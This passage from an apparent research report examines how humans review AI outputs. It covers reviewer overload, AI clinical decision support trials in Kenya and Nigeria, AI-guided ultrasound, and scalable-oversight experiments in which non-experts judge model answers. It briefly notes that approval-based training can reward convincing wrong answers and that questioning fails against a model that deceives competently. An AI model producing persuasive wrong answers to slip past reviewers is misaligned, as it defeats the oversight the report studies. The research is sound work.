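The expert could also read a random tenth of the 740 outputs that the reviewer approved. Those 74 outputs would contain about two flaws, and the expert would probably catch both. This is an inefficient way to fix mistakes, because it adds 28% to the expert's reading and only reduces the number of flaws that get through from 28 to about 26.

An expert audit is a valuable way to measure missed flaws, though one small audit is very imprecise. If the expert finds two flaws in 74 outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from a handful of flaws to about 70 among all 740 outputs. After ten such batches, the expert would have found about 18 flaws, and the interval would narrow to roughly 11 to 28 per batch. An audit can also uncover a shared blind spot that nobody thought to test for, provided the expert can see it and isn't relying on the same AI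 support. The organization could then retrain its reviewers or change the AI support, which would prevent far more misses than the audit corrects.

### When volume outgrows the reviewers

In the example, a fourfold increase in volume brings the expert's reading to 1,040 outputs, slightly more than before the lower tier existed. The tier is still worth having, because an expert working alone with time to read 1,000 of the 4,000 outputs would catch about 90 of the 400 flaws, while the two tiers together catch 288. But the savings in expert time last only until volume grows this much, and the organization also needs four times as many reviewers.

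In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) turns this into a general argument. The load on reviewers is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the available reviewing time grows by only a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed it. One-off improvements only delay this. If the load grows 30% a year and available reviewing time is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years.

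By the same formula, growth would offset the starting case's 74% cut in the expert's reading in about five years. At the recent growth rate of arXiv's submissions, about 40% a year, it would take four.

When reviewers have too little time, they often keep reviewing but do it less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Better AI does not necessarily solve this. Reviewers may spend less time judging each output partly because they have stopped checking carefully, and somebody still has to act on every output they accept.

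Naito concludes that institutions should limit how much material comes in, and proposes charging for reviewers' time according to things a clerk could count, such as pages and patent claims. In simulations with assumed figures, this delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Naito acknowledges a gap in the argument, since the overload never comes if reviewing capacity also grows by a fixed percentage and keeps pace with the load. Improving AI support might achieve that growth, but the AI would take over more of the checking, and overall capacity would depend increasingly on which errors it misses.

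### Two views of who will do the checking

The example treats the supply of reviewers and experts as given. Economists disagree about how AI will change it.

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that computers made information easy to get and so increased the value of the experts who make decisions with it. He thinks AI could reverse this by helping workers with less training make some decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors. Services would become cheaper, and jobs that don't require elite credentials would improve. Autor calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast.

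A longer essay, Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, uses nurse practitioners as the precedent. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor mainly credits new training programs, certification and legal changes, and to a lesser extent electronic records. His evidence about AI comes from experiments in which it helped people write code, business documents and replies to customers. In customer service, new workers with AI reached the level of experienced colleagues in three months rather than ten.

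Autor argues that AI can extend the abilities of people with a sound foundation of training but is a hazard to those without one. For comparison, someone who has never touched electrical pliers could follow a video on replacing a fuse box and start a fire when the box looked different. The essay also describes a trial in which AI failed to improve radiologists' diagnoses because they overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Autor concludes that experts need training in how to use AI.

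The main objection is that this evidence concerns AI that assists people, while AI increasingly does the work itself. Ide and Talamàs accept that co-pilots help the least knowledgeable workers most. In their model, though, AI that can work independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can use it for routine work and concentrate on the exceptions. If such an AI is only as capable as ordinary workers, the least knowledgeable may lose because they compete with it. They conclude that findings about co-pilots may not extend to independent AI. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code. Even the favorable experiments tested whether people produced better work with AI, not whether they could find the faults in work that AI had produced.

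Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to remain scarce. Having an AI do a task gets cheaper as computing does, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people. In their model, that cost equals the verifier's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become known, divided by the verifier's experience. Checking is therefore most expensive where mistakes take years to surface, as in corporate strategy. If checking costs more than a company is willing to spend, the company uses the AI's work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to check samples rather than everything, and to work mainly where failure is expensive for the company responsible, such as in health care and finance.

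They also expect the supply of experts to shrink because of what they call the "missing junior loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work beside someone more experienced, and companies automate that work first. In the model, study and practice together produce new expertise, while existing expertise fades at a constant rate. For example, if study and practice are equally important and practice falls by three quarters, new expertise forms half as fast and the total eventually falls by half. As evidence that the process has begun, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

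AI might also supply the missing practice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) reports Catalini's suggestion that people could use AI to gain years of experience in months. But according to the paper, an AI can also learn a task from a simulation that reproduces it perfectly, so simulated practice can't take people beyond what AI can already do.

Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about having AI verify AI. They think it creates false confidence because the AI doing the checking shares blind spots with the AI being checked. They may be right, but they assume the size of that effect in their model rather than estimate it. They also treat AI verification as a replacement for the human verifier, whereas in tiered review the AI supports a human verifier.

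The strongest reply to the missing junior loop is that companies can avoid it. Xu and colleagues argue that junior employment is falling because companies have chosen to automate junior tasks instead of helping juniors do them. Brynjolfsson and others support this with their finding that junior job losses were much smaller where AI mainly assisted people. But companies may keep choosing automation. In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is higher when AI works independently, and a company that stops training juniors saves money immediately, while the later shortage also affects its competitors.

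The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. A hospital could spend a decade doing what Autor hopes, by giving AI to nurses who trained without it, and then run into the shortage that Catalini and colleagues predict. Tiered review could also serve as an apprenticeship if experts told reviewers what they decided on each escalated output and why. That would use some of the expert time that tiered review is meant to save, and nobody yet knows whether checking an AI's work teaches people as much as doing the work.

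### What medicine could usually rely on

Task-shifting in medicine worked under conditions that review of AI outputs may not meet. They provide questions to ask of the evidence on AI:

- **Does the task stay the same?** Nurses who prescribed HIV drugs used a few standard combinations and could learn from one year's patients how to treat the next year's. Developers replace AI models every few months, and a reviewer who knows one model's typical mistakes may not recognize its successor's.
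- **Do mistakes come to light?** When a hernia comes back or a virus rebounds, the clinic can usually find out within a year and correct whoever was responsible. Missed cancers are an exception in medicine, but a flawed contract or research paper may routinely go unnoticed for years.
- **Does the number of cases stay within limits?** Illness limits how many patients a clinic sees, and Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the overload argument for that reason. Nothing similar limits how many papers or patent applications people can produce with AI.
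- **Is anyone trying to persuade the checker?** Some patients lie, but few try to talk a nurse into the wrong diagnosis. Developers often train AI models on people's approval, which can reward an answer for convincing the reader even when it is wrong. The flaws that remain may then be the ones that reviewers find most convincing.

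## Field trials of AI support for less-trained health workers

A few researchers have tested AI support for less-trained health workers with real patients. Two of the largest studies took place at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers there treat most patients themselves.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, it sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The accompanying instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and examples of acceptable and unacceptable records. The model takes under three seconds on average to return a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

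Green appears as a check mark. Yellow is a bell that the officer may click or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave everything unchanged. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that officers had to ask for advice in an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also had to make red alerts harder to trigger, because early versions raised an alert for almost any gap in a patient's history.

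Here the human does the work and the AI checks it, while an organization short of reviewers needs the reverse. But the officer must then decide whether the AI's objection is right, which resembles reviewing an AI's output.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool, and 108 physicians who knew nothing about it rated the records of 5,666 of these. In the main part of the study, from March onward, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the study's figures, the tool prevented a treatment error in one in 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error was roughly 57% without the tool and 49% with it.

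OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and most of the authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Two physicians on the panel who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance. That disagreement alone would not favor the AI group, but the group's longer notes might. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote 600 characters per visit and the others 490. A rater who sees no mention of a question in the notes may assume the officer never asked it. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where that mistake is easiest to make.

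The tool did little until managers intervened. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the start, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then had experienced colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. AI support therefore seems to have needed someone to audit how officers handled the alerts and follow up on the results.

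Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. That difference is enough to cut the number of patients an officer can see by about a fifth. In the later trial, the median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have been temporary or may depend on how researchers measure it.

The colors were informative but far from reliable. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the last color the software gave for that part of the visit.

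| Final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

Some of the errors in green visits may reflect the raters' inconsistency, but a clinic that sent only red visits to a doctor would still miss many of the errors.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

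### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

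Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients treated with AI support (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 treated without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio, however, favored AI support (0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects if the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. Suppose treatment fails in 4% of patients without AI and 3% with it at one clinic, and in 1% and 0.75% at another. AI support prevents a quarter of the failures at both. But if the officers with AI see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 400 at the second, while the officers without AI see 400 at the first and 1,000 at the second, treatment fails in 33 of the 1,400 patients with AI (2.4%) and 26 of the 1,400 without it (1.9%). AI support then appears harmful overall.

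Something similar probably happened at Penda. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% in the comparison group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their odds ratio accounts for both the clinic and the individual officer, so it is a better estimate than the raw comparison. However, with only 196 failures among 103 officers, a few unusual officers could shift it noticeably.

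The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. The researchers had optimistically planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. If AI support prevents 13% of treatment errors, as in the earlier study, and every treatment failure comes from such an error, failures would fall by 13%. Detecting that would take about 128,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about how patients cluster by officer. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, gave a similar figure of 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The article also describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, without mentioning that the raw count of failures was higher with AI.

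The notes improved again. Family physicians who rated 2,000 records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. But the researchers found no such gain when they counted specific actions. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 degrees, officers made the right decision about whether to give antibiotics for 42% with AI and 46% without. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the AI group and 24% in the group without AI. The groups were small and neither difference was statistically significant, but neither result supports the physicians' higher ratings of the AI group's treatment plans.

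### What the officers did with red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers had followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged 72% of these decisions unjustified.

Most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to act on good advice, so automation bias, which would lead people to accept too much, was not the main problem. Only 82 of the 1,000 alerts fell short of "safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned a sound alert. Officers fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 439 of the unjustified decisions they must have ignored a sound alert or followed it only partly.

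Agweyu and colleagues offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's coaching had halved unresolved alerts a few months earlier. Officers saw the patients in person, so they may also have had reasons for not following the tool that the panel could not see in the records. In the earlier study's survey, one officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

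The 92% figure doesn't cover problems that raised no alert. A reviewer who relied on the tool would also need to know its sensitivity, which seems to have been much worse, given the errors in visits marked green.

### When the judge has also seen the patient

The Penda studies can't separate better care from better records, because the physicians who rated quality saw only what the officer had written. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study to avoid this problem. It ran at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025, with 660 patients and 21 community health extension workers. These workers have a three-year diploma, but their training concentrates on outreach, prevention and basic treatment.

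A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on it, and the worker wrote a revised version. Then a physician examined the same patient from scratch and chose and provided the treatment, so neither the AI's advice nor the health worker's plan affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one was revised. The researchers also arranged tests for malaria, anemia and urinary tract infection in patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom the physician had not thought to test.

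Every patient had a plan with AI and a plan without it, so differences between patients could not bias the comparison. An early software fault always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only later visits for the physicians' ratings.

After seeing the AI's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians found something inappropriate in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The margin of error was about three points either way, so an improvement of more than about four points is unlikely.

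The original plans lacked a needed drug for 38% of patients. AI support reduced this by 2.5 percentage points but increased the number of useless tests by about a quarter. This study is the only one of the three that compared less-trained workers with doctors, and AI support closed very little of the gap between them.

University physicians then reviewed the records of 59 patients. They saw both of the health worker's plans, the on-site physician's notes and the test results, but not the patient. The table compares their ratings with those of the on-site physicians for the same patients.

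| Share of plans with | University physicians, without AI | Change with AI | On-site physicians, without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Likely short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant for the university physicians, but none were for the on-site physicians. With only 59 patients, chance could explain part of the disagreement, and the two estimates for long-term harm are close. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so the error rates are not typical.

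Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model was instructed to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. Yet in one example from the paper, its advice was to recheck a reading of 163/107 immediately and consider starting treatment. The university physicians rated such advice more favorably than the on-site physicians did. They may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. Or the on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about a painful knee and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

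Laboratory tests, which don't depend on either group's opinion, showed little benefit from AI support. Health workers with AI support ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out negative, which saved money. They also ordered 27 more anemia tests, of which one (about 4%) was positive, compared with 11% in the researchers' broad screening, so the AI was not picking out the right patients. AI support barely changed the share of patients who received the wrong treatment for the three conditions or went without treatment they needed.

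### Choosing between good and bad advice

Abaluck and colleagues also examined how well the health workers filtered the AI's advice, a task close to reviewing AI work. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Just over half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, about a third would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The workers followed 34% of the recommendations.

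The health workers were barely selective about which recommendations they accepted. By the paper's averages, they accepted about 37% of those that led toward the physician's plan and 34% of those that led away from it. If we treat them as reviewers, their specificity was 37% and their sensitivity to the bad recommendations was 66%, compared with 35% and 65% for someone who accepted a random 35% of the advice.

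The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. The physicians had ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients with anemia, the same number as the health workers without AI. Another language model, GPT-5, categorized the recommendations and probably got some wrong. But the conclusion would change only if these two problems concealed a great deal of good judgment.

The workers also reported AI errors in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half agreed in a final survey that the AI's advice sometimes contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect the rate was low because each report required a written explanation. A two-minute form could likewise discourage reviewers from escalating cases, and a manager who saw only the reports would think the AI almost never made mistakes.

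Outside the study, the health workers would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Most of the cases were therefore beyond their normal work, and they might do better on cases they would have handled themselves. But if they referred 77% of cases in a tiered system, the physician would save very little time.

### Why better notes did not become better results

The simplest explanation is that AI support improved the record more than the care. The software comments on what is missing from the notes, so an officer can resolve its comments by writing more, and a physician who later reads the fuller notes will tend to be satisfied with them. This fits the large improvement in recorded histories at Penda and the disagreement between the two groups of physicians in Kano. It can't be the whole explanation, because workers in both countries also changed what they prescribed or planned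 to prescribe.

Changing a plan does not help if the advice is based on incomplete information, and the models received only what the health workers had written down. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the model the physician's observations instead of the health worker's. The model's advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan, so missing information was only part of the problem.

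Even good decisions may not measurably affect patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, said in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that most people who visit a family clinic get better anyway, so meaningful improvements in reasoning may change their results only slightly. Penda's care was also better than usual before the trial. Its clinics had regular audits, and an older system of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

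Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, he might well have recovered from his cold and counted as a success despite the missed defect.

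Bad care may score better on some measures of patient outcomes. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought more care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs. Patients who want antibiotics for a cold may be unhappy with a clinician who correctly refuses. An AI that discourages unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care but also increase return visits, which the trial counted as failures if symptoms had not resolved.

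Given these explanations, the AI may have a real benefit that the trial was too small or too short to detect. The AI cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth the cost if using the AI doesn't slow officers down. But none of the three studies supports using AI to give less-trained workers a doctor's responsibilities. In both Penda studies, the officers already treated patients on their own, and the AI was an additional check.

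The models are old by now. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and the trial used a version from May 2025. Korom and colleagues note that stronger models were not yet available when their study began, and that Penda cared more about fast answers than about complex reasoning. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model that gave the advice, but they collected their data in the same months. A newer model would probably give fewer bad recommendations and miss fewer errors. It would help less where officers already had sound alerts and didn't act on them. It could also make the filtering problem worse. If health workers can't tell good advice from bad when half of it is bad, they are unlikely to find the rare mistake in advice that is nearly always good.

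### A narrower task: ultrasound by novices

AI support has produced better results when it helps people with one well-defined task. Ultrasound is the clearest example. Beginners usually struggle to hold the probe at the right angle, and an image from the wrong angle may be useless. Guidance software analyzes the live image, gives directions for moving the probe, and can record automatically when the view is good enough. It uses an image-recognition model trained on standard views, not a general language model.

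*Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025) reports a study of 176 participants at several hospitals. Of the scans by non-experts guided by AI, 98.3% were good enough for diagnosis. The rate was not significantly different for experts working without AI, and the interval for the difference ran from 1.6 percentage points in one direction to 5.0 in the other. The non-experts included medical assistants, respiratory therapists and nurses, according to HealthDay's *AI Can Guide Acquisition of Diagnostic-Quality Lung Ultrasound Images* (2025).

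Novices with AI support have also done well at heart scans, which are harder. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* describes a trial in which an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned the same 240 patients. Five cardiologists who did not know who had done each scan could assess heart size and function about equally well from both. The software recorded clips automatically when a view met its quality threshold, and 99.7% of these were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of the clips the novice recorded manually.

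The scans that novices recorded manually were probably harder cases, in which the software could not find a good view. The difference is still useful, because when the software doesn't record automatically, the user knows that the scan may have failed and can call someone. The health workers in Kano had no comparable signal that a recommendation was wrong.

The novices also had a smaller job, since they took the images and specialists interpreted them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, notes that when eight nurses scanned 240 patients' hearts in an earlier study, experts judged whether the images were adequate for a few simple questions. The study didn't assess whether patients got the right diagnosis or recovered sooner. Most research on AI-guided ultrasound has used the same kind of measure, according to *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*,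 another review. The gap between good notes and good results in Kenya is a reason not to assume that good images lead to better health.

Comparing guided novices with unguided experts also can't show how much of the novices' success is due to the AI, since some might succeed without it after a day's training. The second review cites randomized trials in which guidance made novices faster or improved their images. Other experiments found no immediate benefit for novices. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026), 14 novices and 10 experienced trainees recorded one view of the heart. The guidance improved the experienced trainees' images but not the novices'. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition*, novices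 took a median of 85 seconds to find a view of the abdomen with AI and 53 seconds without it, and their images were no better with it.

Results were also weaker in ordinary rural practice. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, gave six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in Australia about a day of hands-on training, with online lessons and advice on request. The trainees scanned the hearts of 181 patients. Views from beside the breastbone were good enough for diagnosis in 72% of patients, views from the tip of the heart in 55%, and both in only 45%.

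Wright and colleagues conclude that the method suits occasional use where no trained sonographer is available, or triage in which patients with an abnormal scan go on to a full examination. They do not yet recommend it for routine task-shifting. Triage would require the novices' scans to have high sensitivity, because a patient with a falsely normal scan would not be sent for the full examination. The study did not measure sensitivity.

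The protocol *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a study planned in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Midwives will use AI to estimate how far along 969 women are in pregnancy. The researchers will check the estimates rather than the images, using trained sonographers' measurements for comparison.

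## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI answers

Researchers running field trials often can't establish which decision was right for a patient. In laboratory experiments, they can use questions with known answers and count how often people accept a wrong AI answer or reject a right one. However, most participants in these experiments were members of the public who signed up online. They had less relevant training than the reviewers an employer would hire, so their results may understate what such reviewers could do.

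### Sandwiching

A central problem in scalable oversight research is that if nobody can judge an AI's work, nobody can tell whether a method of supervising it has succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, proposed sandwiching experiments to get around this. In these experiments, the model must be better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts, who may not help until they score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good and bad research.

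*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the idea, in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. Five participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialized knowledge. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words but had only five minutes for each, too little time to read the whole story. The second group resembles busy reviewers who could judge the work but don't have time to.

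The model made frequent mistakes, and participants could question it however they liked. Their answers were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model's, and up to 36 points more accurate than their unaided answers. Bowman and colleagues presented this as an encouraging first step and a baseline for better methods. The result seemed to show that people can use an unreliable model to reach more accurate answers than it gives alone, even on questions they can't answer on their own.

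### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People can score higher than a model even if they are bad at checking its answers. Suppose a model answers 65% of exam questions correctly, and a participant knows the answers to 30% of them. If the participant answers those and copies the model on the rest, and the model is equally accurate on both kinds, the participant will score 75.5%. The participant gains over 10 points on the model without evaluating any of its arguments. But the gain comes entirely from questions the participant could have answered alone, so it disappears once the model knows everything the participant knows. All the model's remaining errors are then on questions where the participant copies it.

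In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this strategy in the data from the earlier experiment. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to go better. But people also talk longer about harder questions, which they get wrong more often anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were deferring. The pattern also did not appear in the questions about stories. The strategy probably explains part of the original result, which is all that Recchia and colleagues claim.

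They then ran an experiment in which the strategy could hardly work. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few people know much about any of these. Participants first gave their own answer, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four.

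Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. Anyone who had copied the model's initial answers would have scored 75%, a statistically significant difference. Half of the participants knew they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful, but this had no effect.

Treated as reviewers, participants caught 38% of the model's errors, since they answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where its initial answer was wrong. But they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, and because correct answers were three times as common, they rejected more correct answers than they caught errors. In a tiered system where participants passed every answer they disagreed with to an expert, the expert would have read 23% of the answers and seen 38% of the errors. That is better than picking answers at random and slightly better than the Nigerian health workers'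 filtering of AI advice, but most of the errors would still have been missed.

Some of the 72 successes also had little to do with judgment. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or both. So questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues point out that questioning would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

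Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They were significantly more accurate than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Overall accuracy was 73% for these participants and 69% for the others, a difference that was not significant.

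### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

The participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had done well on a trial task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions on the same subjects. The freelancers gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

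Freelancers who had the list of suggested points were no more accurate than those without it (73% versus 74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

On average, freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion. Requiring reviewers to "verify the sources" could likewise make them spend more time on each answer and become more confident in the wrong ones.

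The freelancers could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. An organization could therefore ask reviewers how sure they are as well as for a verdict, and escalate the answers they are least sure of.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time, as often as people who had seen one. Their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but seeing the AI's answer may have moved both weak and strong researchers toward its level of accuracy. If so, seeing it first would hurt the best reviewers' accuracy the most. All the freelancers gave a quick guess beforehand, but that apparently didn't protect them enough from the AI's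 influence. As with the emergency clinicians whom Chan and Chen compared, it would be useful to identify the best reviewers.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work. The models were also old by then.

The results do fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose findings Recchia and colleagues summarize, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to gain when people were creating something and to lose when they were making a decision. It usually beat both when the human was better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Reviewing is a decision, and organizations mostly want help reviewing AI that is already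 better than their reviewers, so both patterns are unfavorable for them. However, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss, so the average may mainly reflect older systems.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

One way to improve results is to give people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on a realistic task, fact-checking 1,918 sentences that Gemini models had written in reply to users. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence.

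The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

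They then tested which kind of AI help would improve the raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences by showing separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What the raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% |
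| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, with the AI's confidence as well | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so overall they did not help significantly. Only the search results and quotations helped in one case without hurting in the other, and they raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The raters presumably had to judge for themselves whether a quotation supported the sentence, and a quotation could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

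This seems to conflict with the finding that online research made people more confident in wrong answers. The difference may be that the freelancers had already read the AI's conclusion, while these raters had not. If so, whether reviewers already know the AI's conclusion matters more than whether they look at evidence. Withholding the conclusion is easy in fact-checking but harder when reviewers are judging an argument for a conclusion, such as a diagnosis with an explanation.

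The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote among raters who saw the evidence. Jain and colleagues compare this with the previous 89.3%, but the raters behind that figure had worked earlier and without AI help. Many of the later raters may have had more practice, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

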